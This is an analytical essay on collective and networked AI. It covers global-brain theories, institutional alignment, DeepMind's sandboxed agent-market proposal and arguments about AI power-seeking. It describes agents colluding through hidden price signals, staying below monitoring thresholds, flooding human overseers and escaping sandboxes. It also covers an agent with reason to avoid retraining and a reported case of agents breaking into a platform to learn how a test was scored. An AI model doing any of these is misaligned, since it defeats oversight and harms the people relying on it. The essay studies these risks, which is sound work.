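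His treatment of free riders, who take from a group without contributing, raises another difficulty. He argues that sharing knowledge does not use it up, so free riders on the web do little harm. He overlooks readers' limited attention, which the drug regulator runs short of when a maker's agents send it more queries than its staff can answer. He also argues that majorities press their beliefs and morals on minorities, so a lone cheat gives in, and that groups whose rules favour cooperation outcompete the rest. But the same pressure would also make a lone dissenter who happens to be right give in, removing the variety that he thinks the system needs.

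Heylighen's prediction that values and standards would converge is easier to check. He gave three reasons for it. Countries that cut themselves off fall behind. When people choose between equally good options, they tend to take the one they encounter most often, until a single standard is left. And basic values are already universal, since every culture condemns murder and theft and prizes health, friendship and honesty.

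The World Values Survey has asked people about their values since 1981. Among about 406,000 respondents in 76 countries, differences between countries grew on 27 of 40 values between 1981 and 2022, most sharply on tolerance and self-expression. For example, 39 percent of Australians and 32 percent of Pakistanis once said that obedience is an important quality in a child. In the latest surveys, the figures were 18 and 49 percent. However, countries in the same region grew more alike, and the worldwide divergence has slowed. Within the United States, political opinion was also more polarised in 2024 than in 1988. Communication has evidently not brought people together, though these findings do not prove that it drives them apart.

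Heylighen could reply that the survey covers disputed questions such as divorce and euthanasia, and that basic values are as widely shared as ever. Even if so, a system that aims at the greatest happiness for the greatest number would have to settle the disputed questions too. Settling on whatever is most common works for video formats because few people care which one wins, but people do care about divorce.

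### Thirty people in one document

In *Collective Thinking*, Heylighen describes his attempt to observe a group thinking at the Noosphere Lab, an event at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel in which about thirty people, some in the room and some online, edited the same Google document at the same time. The experiment tested stigmergy, in which participants coordinate by responding to traces that others have left. Termites, for example, add mud where they find mud, and so build columns that none of them planned. Wikipedia's editors similarly respond to the current state of an article, but over years. The organisers wanted to know whether the process could work within an hour.

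Nobody led the group or assigned tasks. The editors were anonymous, and any of them could add, move or delete anything. In one session they had to write a story, with no setting or plot given. So much text appeared and changed at once that participants found it hard to follow the narrative, but they removed inconsistencies, joined fragments and had a story called *The Museum of Unfinished* by the end of the hour. In the other session they wrote a discussion paper on stigmergy itself. This seemed easier, because people could work on different parts, such as definitions, examples and objections. The draft contained repetitions, gaps and shifts in terminology.

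Heylighen tentatively concludes that the method suits tasks that divide into fairly independent parts, and that cutting and correcting matter at least as much as adding. He also suggests that anonymity made people readier to change one another's text, and that they did not need to know who was doing what because they could respond to the document.

These are reasonable impressions from a single event. He defines collective intelligence as a group's capacity to do better than its members would separately, but he reports no comparison with people writing alone and leaves readers to judge the quality of the story. The participants had prepared ideas for the discussion paper but not for the story, which may explain the difference as well as his theory does. The experiment also did not test what happens when AI systems join in, which he raises as an open question. The setting was unusually easy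 to oversee because everybody could read the single document in full, yet thirty people still had trouble following it.

### Schneider's Global Brain Argument

The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, starts from a similar picture and is much less hopeful. The paper comes from lectures that she gave in Lisbon in June 2024, and she completed it in January 2025. Her argument has four premises:

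1. AI continues to get smarter until one or more "hyperintelligent" systems exist.
2. One or more of these systems is a global brain, with an integrated worldwide presence on the internet that includes leading apps and search engines or cooperates with them.
3. People become two-way nodes in this global brain by connecting to it.
4. If the first three premises hold, the connected people become part of a global brain.

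The conclusion is that connected people become part of a global brain.

Her term "hyperintelligence" covers two kinds of system. A superintelligence, which does not yet exist, would outdo people at everything. A savant system far outdoes people in some respects and fails in ways that normal adults do not. Her example is large language models, which can write ten pages in seconds but also invent facts, flatter their users and repeat the biases of their training data. Savants exist, so she counts the first premise as true. She also thinks it is a mistake to watch only for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs like a normal human in all respects. Developers would have to dumb a savant down to make it fit that description, and a savant could become superintelligent without ever being an AGI. The savant label still suits the models of late 2026, which are far better at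 writing code than at designing tests of AI.

The second premise depends on her definition of a global brain as a hyperintelligent system that draws on much of the internet's content, has many of the abilities of a human brain, such as memory and prediction, and includes data centres, sensors and people. It is also a complex adaptive system, like an economy or a flock of birds. The parts of such a system learn and adjust to one another, no centre directs all of them, and the whole reorganises itself in response to internal and external events.

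Its behaviour shows weak emergence. Schneider takes this term from the philosopher David Chalmers, who applies it when a large-scale phenomenon arises from small-scale parts but is "unexpected given the principles governing the low-level domain". A recession is a plausible example, because it arises from ordinary decisions to save, hire and spend, yet none of the rules that households and firms follow is about recessions. Weak emergence is not mysterious, unlike strong emergence, in which nobody could deduce the large-scale phenomenon from the parts even in principle.

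Schneider offers Alphabet, Google's parent company, as an example of a global brain in the making. Its email, maps, documents and search services share data and models, and it is hard to avoid all of them when colleagues edit everything in Google Docs. She puts Google's share of web searches at about 92 percent. She does not claim to know whether a global brain already exists, partly because governments may run secret systems that draw on the public ones, but she expects the second premise to come true within five to ten years.

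As for the third premise, a fixed camera on a beach is a one-way node that sends data and receives nothing back. A two-way or "dynamical" node (d-node) also receives feedback and changes in response. Brain implants would make people d-nodes, but she thinks social media already do. A platform records what holds a user's attention, uses this to choose the next item and learns from the reaction. She cites brain research suggesting that a stream of alarming items favours quick emotional learning over deliberation, so the user changes as well as the platform.

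Schneider distinguishes two forms of global brain. In the "leashed" form, an organisation controls the system. The autonomous form sets goals and acts on them without continuous human oversight, and its goals may have drifted from those of the people who built it. Autonomy in her sense does not require free will, beliefs or desires. A system can also be partly leashed and partly autonomous. A leash does not make the system safe for everyone, since a government could use a leashed global brain to watch its whole population. Schneider also thinks that a leashed system may become autonomous over time.

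The distinction is useful, but it also shows that the argument's conclusion may be modest. If a leashed system counts as a global brain, the second premise requires little more than a large company with well-connected services and a capable model. The conclusion is then that Google's customers are part of Google's system, which few people would deny. The conclusion is alarming only if the global brain is autonomous, and Schneider gives reasons to worry about such a system but no example of one.

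### Part of a mind, or only a user

The fourth premise, that connected people are part of a brain, gets less defence than the others, although the argument depends heavily on it. Being in a feedback loop with a system can't be enough to make someone part of it. Someone who turns the heating down when the room is too warm is in a feedback loop with the boiler, but we wouldn't call that person part of the heating system.

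Philosophers have discussed a related question under the name of the extended mind. Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998 that a mind's physical basis can include things outside the head. Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and needs a notebook to function. They argued that if the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, being made of paper is not a good reason to exclude it from his mind. Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa answered that what Otto reads reaches him through his eyes, like any other information, and is not integrated with his thinking as the brain's own processes are. Another objection is that a healthy person who leaves a laptop at home can still think well, so the laptop was never part of the mind.

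Schneider reports a later example from Clark, in which Diva loses the ability to do division through brain damage and a silicon chip restores it. Most people would probably agree that the chip is now part of how Diva thinks. If so, non-biological material can be part of a mind when it is connected in the right way, and it is hard to see why moving the chip outside the skull and linking it by radio would change this. Schneider accepts the example but sides with the critics about laptops, and concludes that a person can be a d-node without having an extended mind.

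That is a sensible position, and it weakens the word "part" in her conclusion. Most d-nodes today are people with phones, whose minds have not merged. They can still belong to a cognitive system as Hutchins's sailors did, who fixed their ship's position as a team and not alone. By that standard, being part of the system depends on what others do with a person's contribution. A nurse who reports a case of liver failure is part of the drug-safety network because the analysts count the report. Someone who scrolls through a video feed contributes a few clicks among billions, and is better described as a user or a source of data.

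Otto also wrote his own notebook, whereas a d-node relies on a feed or a chatbot that someone else designed, that keeps changing, and that may serve an advertiser. The extended mind is a theory of how people take things into their thinking. Schneider describes something closer to the reverse, in which a larger system takes people into its thinking.

Heylighen calls the word "brain" a metaphor, though he hopes to turn it into a working model. He also grants that weaker theories of globalisation would yield most of his predictions. The comparison is useful because it suggests questions to investigate. Someone who thinks of the internet as an organism will ask what serves as its immune system, a question that probably wouldn't occur to someone who thinks of it as trade. But this usefulness is not evidence of a mind. Schneider does not claim that a global brain would be conscious, and nobody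 has answered Spencer's point that the feeling and thinking go on in the members.

The neurons in a brain also live or die together, whereas a drug's maker can prosper while the regulator fails. An economy is therefore a better comparison, and Schneider uses it too. Her two problems about control depend only on that comparison, so they remain even if there is no global brain.

### Systems that no one owns

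The control problem in AI safety usually concerns a single machine that outthinks its makers, but the megasystem control problem that Schneider developed with Kyle Kilian concerns many interacting machines. Competing companies build AI services with different aims and test each one separately. Once the services interact, with users trying to subvert some of them, the combination may do things that none of the companies intended. No company or government has the authority or capacity to correct the whole system. Schneider compares fixing one chatbot at a time to studying a single bird to explain a flock.

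The drug-safety network could run into this without any hostility. Suppose the regulator's agents send back reports whose wording they do not recognise. The hospitals' agents, whose owners want reports accepted quickly, gradually learn to use standard phrases, so "yellow eyes and itching after the second dose" becomes "jaundice". The regulator's duplicate checker, which another firm built, merges reports that look alike. As the wording grows more uniform, the checker merges more reports about different patients, and forty cases of liver damage are counted as twenty-five, too few to trigger an investigation. Every agent passes its own maker's tests. The lost cases follow from how the agents work, but someone who read each agent's rules would be unlikely to predict them, so this is weak emergence on a small scale.

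Each fix also causes another problem. If the regulator loosens its duplicate checker, real duplicates return and raise false alarms. If the hospitals forbid rewording, the queries pile up again. A good solution has to change the duplicate checker and the rewording together, but the hospitals and the regulator have different suppliers and budgets.

Schneider gives little evidence that such effects are common or severe. Her main example is an OpenAI experiment in which AI teams playing hide-and-seek stockpiled objects to gain an advantage over their opponents. Experiments on large groups of present-day agents provide more direct evidence. She also overstates how helpless governments are, at least within one country. Nobody controls an economy, but governments steer economies by constraining everyone in them, as Heylighen says they should. A drug regulator can dictate the form in which hospitals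 and manufacturers send it information, and can refuse whatever does not comply. Its power does not extend to suppliers abroad or to systems it does not know about.

Schneider calls this last difficulty the network identification problem. Neither users nor specialists can tell where a system they are connected to begins and ends. One app may serve several networks that each use the data differently, and some participants may be hidden. She infers that people may not know what kind of cognitive system they belong to, or even how many they belong to. They then struggle to judge the information they get from it, because they can't trace where it came from.

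Suppose a patient in the drug-safety network feels ill and asks a chatbot about it. The chatbot mentions an old warning about the patient's pills, the patient repeats this to the nurse, and the nurse reports the pills as the suspected cause. The committee counts the report as fresh evidence, although its own warning helped to produce it. The hospital's agents and the maker's agents may also run on the same company's model, which would make their readings of a case only partly independent. No diagram of the reporting system would include the chatbot or the model's supplier, whereas everyone on Hutchins's ship could find out who was on the bridge.

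A regulator can still test a system whose boundaries it cannot identify. With the hospitals' agreement, it could send invented cases through the whole chain and count how many reach the committee's list intact. If only six in ten did, it would know that something between the ward and the committee was losing or altering cases, even if it did not yet know which agent or company was responsible. The method would stop working if the agents learned to recognise the invented cases and handled them more carefully.

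## AI as a member of institutions: societies of people and agents

Nobody designed or runs the global brain that Heylighen and Schneider describe. Courts, companies and regulators also consist of many interacting parts, but people deliberately set them up with official roles, rules and penalties. Several researchers with ties to Google want to give AI agents such roles alongside people, and to build new institutions for them. AI would still be a component of a larger system, but someone would have written that system's rules.

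### Leaps in intelligence as social inventions

In their *Science* essay *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), like Heylighen, think it almost certainly wrong to expect a "singularity" brought about by one self-improving machine. Their proposal starts from the claim that every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new way of living together rather than from better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the social group. Language let each generation build on what the last had learned. Writing, law and bureaucracy then coordinated people over longer periods than any one person could. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy.

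They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of agents. One person may direct many agents, one agent may serve many people, or many people and many agents may collaborate in changing combinations. An agent with a hard problem can copy itself, give each copy a part, and merge the results.

The examples do not all support the claim. Writing and law fit it well, because they added to what people could do together without changing anyone's brain. The primate example fits badly because it rests on the social brain hypothesis, which holds that life in larger groups favoured animals with larger brains, and so improved individual ability. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size long before anyone kept accounts. If social life and individual ability raised each other, there is little historical reason to rule out a single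 very capable machine.

The network scientist Petter Holme raises a different objection in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. Groups can also make people stupider, and he points to the diminishing returns on investment in science. He suggests that collective intelligence may have brought humanity to its present knowledge, and that collective stupidity may now cancel any further gain. Agents trained on that knowledge would then reach the same limit. Holme says nobody knows whether this is true, and he thinks researchers should find out before going further. He also thinks they should stop drawing conclusions about agents from human society, because commercial pressure may soon make agents quite unlike people.

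The wall looks unlikely, given how quickly agents have improved at long tasks, but those measurements mostly concern single agents rather than what groups add. Holme's warning about analogies is harder to answer. Evans and his co-authors need evidence from AI itself to answer it, and they have some.

### Arguments inside a reasoning model

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before it answers. Such models solve more hard problems than ordinary chat models, and the simplest explanation is that they spend longer on them. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the working helps because it takes the form of a discussion between different voices. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had a related idea in 1986, when he described the mind as a society of small processes, each too simple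 to think. His description appears in *Minsky's Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack* (Ananthaswamy, 2026).

Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems, mostly in logic, mathematics and science, to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models, including a close relative of each. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked their written reasoning for four conversational habits: asking and answering questions, changing viewpoint, setting viewpoints against each other, and reconciling them. On the same problem and at similar length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely than its relative's to include questions and answers, 21 points more likely to include a change of viewpoint and 19 points more likely to reconcile viewpoints. For QwQ-32B, the gaps ranged from 29 to 46 points across the four habits. The habits were more common on harder problems.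 In DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about how to rewrite one sentence, Gemini identified seven voices, including one that proposed alternatives and one that objected to changes of meaning.

An AI judge may detect voices that aren't there. As a check, the team gave it 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. It assigned 82 percent of the text to the right person when there were two speakers and 69 percent when there were four.

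These findings show only that conversation and accuracy are correlated. To test whether one causes the other, the team altered the internal activity of a smaller model that imitates DeepSeek-R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates this activity into thousands of features, each active in a particular kind of text. They strengthened a feature that responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" while the model played Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can reach 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Over 1,024 puzzles, strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8 percent.

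They also trained a small model on the puzzle, and its accuracy climbed from near zero to about 58 percent. Although they rewarded only correct answers and the right format, the model began to question and contradict itself. By step 120 of 250, it was writing in two distinct voices that called themselves "we". In another test, they compared models that had first learned to imitate dialogues with models that had first learned to imitate monologues, using the same problems and correct answers. After 40 steps of reward training, the dialogue version solved 38 percent of the puzzles and the monologue version 28 percent. With a second small model, the figures after 150 steps were 40 and 18 percent.

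Evans and colleagues overstate their evidence when they present it as proof that conversation causes the accuracy advantage of leading models on hard tasks. For the large models, the evidence is still a statistical association. The causal experiments used models with three to eight billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1, and tested them on number puzzles and spotting false headlines.

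Even in the small models, conversation may not be what improves performance. Strengthening the surprise feature added almost 28 points, but randomly chosen conversational features beat randomly chosen other features by only about 4. Suppressing the surprise feature made the model less conversational but lowered its performance by only 3 points. The habit of stopping to check a result, which became much more frequent when the team strengthened the feature, may have helped most. The team attributes part of the gain to such habits, but more of it to a direct effect.

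The voices also all belong to one model, which limits what the result can show about groups. They share the same training and read the same problem, so none has information that is unavailable to the others. The nurse in the drug-safety network matters because she saw a patient nobody else saw. Kim and colleagues have good evidence that argument improves reasoning, but this does not show that many agents know more than one. Their result also lends some support to the singularity that Evans and his co-authors reject, because a single machine that can generate its own sceptical voices has less need of a society.

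### Whether the two Evans papers agree

Evans also co-wrote, with Farrell, Gopnik and Shalizi, the 2025 article that treats large models as social technologies, and the 2026 essay cites it. Both papers attribute the models' abilities to the recorded exchanges of millions of people and say that societies should respond by building institutions.

The 2025 article and the essay disagree about what the models are. The article calls it a category error to treat them as minds, while the essay predicts cooperation and conflict among "multitudes of socially intelligent minds", most of them non-biological. The article allowed that an artificial system might one day gain abilities that the earlier models lacked. Evans could argue that the agents of 2026 have done so, but the essay does not make that argument.

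A simpler way to reconcile them is to drop the word "minds", since a member of an institution may only need to do its job, whatever goes on inside it. Kim and colleagues similarly take no position on whether a model's reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. Without the word "minds", the papers are compatible in theory but still differ in practice. The institutions in the 2025 article govern the people who own and use AI, whereas the essay calls for institutions in which AI systems hold some of the offices.

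### Institutional alignment

Developers get models to behave well largely by training them on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can work for billions of agents that interact mostly with one another. They propose institutional alignment, which would govern AI systems through roles, rules and mutual checks.

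Their model is the courtroom. "Judge", "attorney" and "jury" are positions with fixed duties, and a trial can proceed whoever fills them. A drug regulator could hold hearings this way. One agent would argue that the reports show harm, another would argue that they do not, and a third would rule on the evidence, subject to appeal to the human committee. Nobody would need to know whether the first agent cares about patients, because the second would have a strong incentive to find flaws in its case.

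The analogy leaves out how carefully courts control who fills each role. They dismiss jurors who know the defendant, and judges with an interest in the case have to step aside. Lawyers follow the rules partly because they can lose their licences. Roles constrain people who are independent of one another and have something to lose, but AI agents may not be independent or have anything to lose.

The essay applies the same idea to government. A labour ministry's AI could check whether a company's hiring algorithm puts some groups at a disadvantage, and a court's AI could check whether a ministry's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. Governments would build values such as transparency and due process into these auditors. Without such auditors, the essay argues, the American markets regulator would have to rely on business graduates with spreadsheets to counter collusion between AI-assisted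 trading platforms. This is a fair point about the speed of human staff, but an official who relies on an auditing system oversees decisions only indirectly, by judging the auditor.

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) worry in *Institutional AI* that a capable model may acquire aims its developers did not intend, may ignore its safety training when that training gets in the way, and may collude with other agents even if each behaves well alone. They propose a governance graph, a formal description of who may act, what others can observe, which actions are penalized and how evidence is kept. The graph is meant to make obeying the rules an agent's best option, whatever its aims.

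A companion paper, also called *Institutional AI* (2026), tests this in a simulated Cournot market. In such a market sellers choose how much to supply, and the price falls as the total rises. Sellers can therefore profit by dividing the products between them, so that each faces no competition in its own. One way to detect this is to add up the squares of the sellers' market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

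The sum of squared market shares is 0.5 when two sellers share a product equally (0.5² + 0.5²) and 1 when one seller makes all the sales. The experiment compared a market without rules, one where the agents' instructions forbade collusion, and one where the system enforced rules during trading. Sellers divided the market less under enforced rules than in either of the other two markets. The result supports the central idea that penalties work better than instructions, but the organisers of a simulation can see every sale. Pierucci and colleagues warn that agents can hide signals to one another in prices, timing or product descriptions.

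### General ability without a general machine

In September 2026 the newly founded DeepMind Institute, part of Google's main AI laboratory, took up the idea. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) argue that AGI may arrive as a society of agents that can do more together than any one model. Their title recalls symbiogenesis, the merging of separate organisms into a new form of life. A Santa Fe Institute working group has explored it as an alternative to seeing AI as a servant or a master (*Could humans live symbiotically with AI?*).

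*Agent networks* (Neely, 2026) holds that an agent only looks like one thing and is really a temporary assembly of models, memories and tools. It quotes a line that places the intelligence of such a network in "the embedded rules, procedures, precedents, and feedback mechanisms of the scaffold". Hutchins made nearly the same point about the navigation team he studied. The essay adds that a well-organised set of models can often outperform a single model that is nominally smarter.

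Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, had already asked what this would mean for safety. They call the result patchwork AGI, a network that can do whatever people routinely do although no single member can. In their example, an agent that has to produce a financial report sends a second agent to find news and company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse trends, and then combines the results.

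Tomašev and colleagues expect this mainly for economic reasons. The best model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper specialists, and common protocols let these specialists find one another and exchange requests. If connecting them becomes nearly free, the network could grow faster than its safety measures. A new program for distributing tasks could also suddenly raise the network's abilities, possibly without anyone noticing. To detect this, Tomašev and colleagues would track the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete and look for "intelligence cores", clusters of agents with stable and unusually dense connections.

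When they wrote, most models could manage software tasks of less than three hours. Single agents now do far longer tasks, and one could probably write the whole financial report. A network is therefore less necessary for general intelligence than it seemed in 2025, though cost remains a reason to build one. The Russian news report *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта* (2026) says the researchers concede there is no convincing evidence yet of a network with general intelligence.

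*From AGI to ASI* (2026), another Google DeepMind report, describes superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people. Large groups of agents are one of four routes the report considers for reaching it, alongside bigger models, new technical approaches and AI that improves AI. Shane Legg, a cofounder of the company, is one of the report's fourteen authors, according to Faster, Please!'s *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*.

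According to *Что будет после AGI* (2026), Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind cautiously estimates that the supply of agents could grow more than a thousandfold by 2030 and a billionfold within a decade. But he also expects losses from poor coordination as groups grow, along with spreading errors, manipulation and collusion. Without a good division of labour, a billion agents would be more like a crowd than a company, as Simon would have predicted.

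### A market with walls

Tomašev and colleagues want agents to deal with one another inside a virtual market, separate from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Agents would reach outside data only through approved channels, and a person would check payments and other consequential outputs before they took effect. But the market is useful only because it affects the outside world, and agents could escape through any channel that makes it useful. A capable network of agents could also manipulate its human checkers or send them more requests than they could read.

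To enter, an agent would need a cryptographic identity linked to a verified legal owner, as would any agent it created. It would register a role that determined which data and software it could use. A hospital's drafting agent, for instance, could read patient records and submit reports but not edit the regulator's database. Each agent would also have to pass tests of its resistance to manipulation, run in its own isolated environment, leave a record that people could audit, and stop when an authorised overseer told it to. Filters would check shared pages for instructions planted by attackers.

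Once inside the market, the agent would follow rules on transactions. Smart contracts, programs that release payment when certain conditions hold, would check that the work was complete and within limits. Because a simple program cannot tell a good report from a bad one, another AI system would often judge the work. For risky tasks, the agent would put down a deposit, which it would lose if it behaved maliciously or negligently. Careful agents cost more to run and might lose business to careless ones, so the market would award safety certificates that could allow certified agents to charge more.

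Taxes would apply to actions that harm others. A small charge on every message would discourage floods of requests, including queries a drug's maker might use to swamp the regulator. Another tax would charge agents for adding repetitive entries to a shared database, with a high fee for an entry that was 95 percent redundant. In the drug-safety network this second tax would be a mistake, because it would discourage hospitals from sending the similar reports that reveal a dangerous drug. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that repetition is sometimes useful, but a rule that is sensible in general can easily prevent an institution from collecting the information it exists to collect.

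To allow audits, the market would record every transaction in a ledger that agents could add to but not delete from. Each entry would include a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one, so any later change would be detectable. Investigators could then trace a harmful result back through the chain of delegation. Agents' reputations would be based on these records, and an agent that broke trust could lose its credentials, deposit and access. Software would search for circular trades and prices that move together suspiciously.

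Oversight would be partly automated. Circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if messages, resource use or the creation of new agents surged, as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. The thresholds would have to change and stay secret, or agents would learn to remain just below them. Barriers between sub-markets and caps on resources would stop a group's abilities from growing too fast. Trained human overseers from several independent bodies could investigate and intervene, and testers would continually attack the market to find its weaknesses.

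Ordinary law would also apply, with liability, technical standards, compulsory insurance, limits on how much computing power one group may hold, and international agreements. Tomašev and colleagues recognise a danger in their own design, because whoever runs the register of identities and the emergency stop has great power, and a company, a government or the network itself might capture that power.

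They argue that a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because its agents' dealings are visible while one model's internal workings are opaque. Messages and payments can be observed, but collusion is harder to detect, since pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high just by watching the market, without communicating. The proposed market also does not exist, and owners whose agents already operate on the open internet would need a reason to move them into a walled-off one.

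### Copies and related auditors

Many of these safeguards assume that an agent is a distinct individual, like a citizen or a company, but software can be copied. If an owner copies an agent together with its secret key, both programs can sign as the same agent. If the copy gets a new key, an agent with a ruined reputation can return under a clean name. Removing one copy does not affect the others, and a jury of twelve copies gives something closer to one independent judgment than to twelve.

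Tomašev and colleagues respond by tying each identity to a legal owner, so that the penalty reaches someone who cannot be copied. This is probably the right approach, but it moves the burden back to people and companies. According to *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта*, the researchers accept that identifiers can be copied and forged, that no system exists to manage them at the required scale, and that monitoring every interaction may cost too much.

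Copying also weakens mutual checks. Suppose three auditing systems each miss one dangerous case in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same case one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But suppose two cases in every hundred fool all three because the same company trained their underlying model. Then at least two in a hundred get through, about twenty times as many, and adding more auditors of the same kind would not catch them. Mistakes that several sources tend to make together are called correlated errors.

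Evans and colleagues want government auditors to have different values from the systems they check. Different values are not enough, because a system that cares about fairness can still overlook a pattern that its training never taught it to detect. Tomašev and colleagues say that their layers of defence work only if the layers fail for largely unrelated reasons, and that AI judges should come from independent bodies. But they also see an advantage in the fact that agents may be copies of one model, since copies coordinate easily and are less likely to have conflicting aims. This similarity would also help agents conspire, and a regulator would have to give up some efficiency to get auditors that disagree. Experiments on cheating in groups of agents test such checks more directly.

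### When a network counts as an agent, and who answers for it

Tomašev and colleagues distinguish agents that interact like traders in a financial market from agents that form a single body like a company. For the second case they draw on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose book *Group Agency* (2011) explains how an organisation can hold views and act on them. In List and Pettit's account, an agent has a picture of the world and aims, and acts on those aims in light of that picture. A group can meet these conditions through its procedures, without collective consciousness.

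A group agent's views can differ from those of its members. For example, a committee of three has a rule to issue a warning if the reports are reliable and the pattern is too strong to be chance.

| Member | Are the reports reliable? | Is the pattern too strong for chance? | Issue a warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

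A majority of the committee accepts each of the two reasons for a warning, but a majority also rejects the warning. If the committee adopts the majority's answer to every question, it contradicts itself. It can avoid this by voting only on the reasons and letting them determine the decision, but it will then issue a warning that two of its three members oppose. Unlike a crowd, a group that keeps its views consistent in a way like this has views of its own.

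By this standard the drug-safety network is not an agent. When its software merges forty cases into twenty-five, the hospitals' files conflict with the regulator's list, and nothing in the network detects the conflict. The regulator, the hospitals and the maker are group agents that interact through the network. A firm run entirely by AI agents could qualify if it kept a record of its aims and had a procedure for settling disagreements. An intelligence core might or might not. Investigators could test one by giving contradictory facts to different members and checking whether the group resolved them, since dense connections alone would not show that it is an agent.

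Whether a network of agents is itself an agent affects who is responsible for the harm it causes. If it is not, the law has to look for responsible parties among the owners and organisers of its parts. If it is, Tomašev and colleagues suggest following corporate law, which holds the firm liable and not each employee. List and Pettit call a group agent responsible only if it also faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options, and controls which one it takes. A company that meets these conditions also has assets and directors, but a newly self-assembled network may have neither. Deposits and insurance could compensate the network's victims, but they would not identify who should have prevented the harm.

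List and Pettit also hold that a group's responsibility does not cancel that of the people who designed it or acted for it. Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, accepts that whether a person or an AI fills a role may not affect the quality of the work, but he wants a named person to answer for the whole system and not just for one model in it. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, think the necessary institutions are still missing. They regard algorithms themselves as institutions, because algorithms set the rules under which people interact. On this view, an AI agent both acts under the rules and is part of them, which makes it harder to hold to account through its role.

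People could also belong to such a network without running it. If a collective of agents set the objectives and hired people only for narrow expert tasks or physical errands, Tomašev and colleagues would still call it patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense. Humans would also remain in the loop, as Evans and colleagues promise. A nurse who takes a blood sample because the hospital's agent requested it is in the loop but has no say in what the sample is for.

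## AI as a rival: displacement and conflicting goals

An AI agent can take away a nurse's say over her own work even if it has no goals she would object to. Other accounts of AI as a rival describe systems that act against people in pursuit of their own goals, as Schneider's autonomous global brain would. Writers on AI often conflate these two dangers, which call for different remedies. Better training or a working off switch could remove a danger that comes from a system's goals, but even a perfectly obedient system could lead institutions to stop needing people.

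### Why an AI might seek power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the argument about conflicting goals widely known. Its two main premises already appear in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). One of them, the orthogonality thesis, holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction and planning, so a highly intelligent system could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on one island. Bostrom adds that the thesis would hold even if there were moral truths that every fully rational being had to obey, because a superb planner might lack whatever it takes to grasp them.

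Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that a few intermediate goals help with nearly every final goal. A system can do more for its goal if it continues to exist. It also has a reason to keep that goal unchanged, since a later version with another goal would work for something else. These reasons don't depend on machines having urges. Most people file tax returns without any drive to do so, because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of other things they want. Suppose the drug regulator trains an agent to clear its backlog of reports. A week offline for retraining would leave reports uncleared, and the retraining might change the agent's goal, so a good enough planner would have a reason to avoid both.

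Joe Carlsmith built a six-step argument on this idea, and Thorstad (2026) sets it out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* in order to attack it. The steps are that (1) it becomes feasible by 2070 to build powerful AI agents; (2) there are strong incentives to do so; (3) agents with the right goals are much harder to build than agents with the wrong goals that still look attractive to use; (4) some of the agents with the wrong goals seek power over people; (5) this grows until humanity as a whole has lost power; and (6) that loss is an existential catastrophe. Each step is conditional on the ones before, so a reader can multiply the probabilities. Someone who thought each step 80 percent likely, given the earlier ones, would put the probability of all six at about 26 percent.

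Thorstad disputes the inference that an agent will pursue something because it is useful to the agent's goals. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent with several goals need not sacrifice all the others for one. The argument he criticizes also depends on agents seeking enough power to permanently disempower everyone, and very few people want that much power.

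People who worry about AI cite cases where training went wrong. Developers rewarded one agent for having few visibly dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems and that language models understand what people mean. He gave GPT-4o an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours to test drugs on. The model refused and gave the right moral reasons.

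That answer shows that the model can identify what people condemn, but it is weaker evidence of what an agent will do when finishing a task requires a forbidden action. In July 2026, OpenAI agents on a security test broke into another company's platform, apparently to learn how the test was scored. They sought access because it was useful, as Bostrom predicted, though on a small scale. But they do not seem to have sought lasting control over anyone, so the incident does not close the gap Thorstad describes between taking some power and taking all of it.

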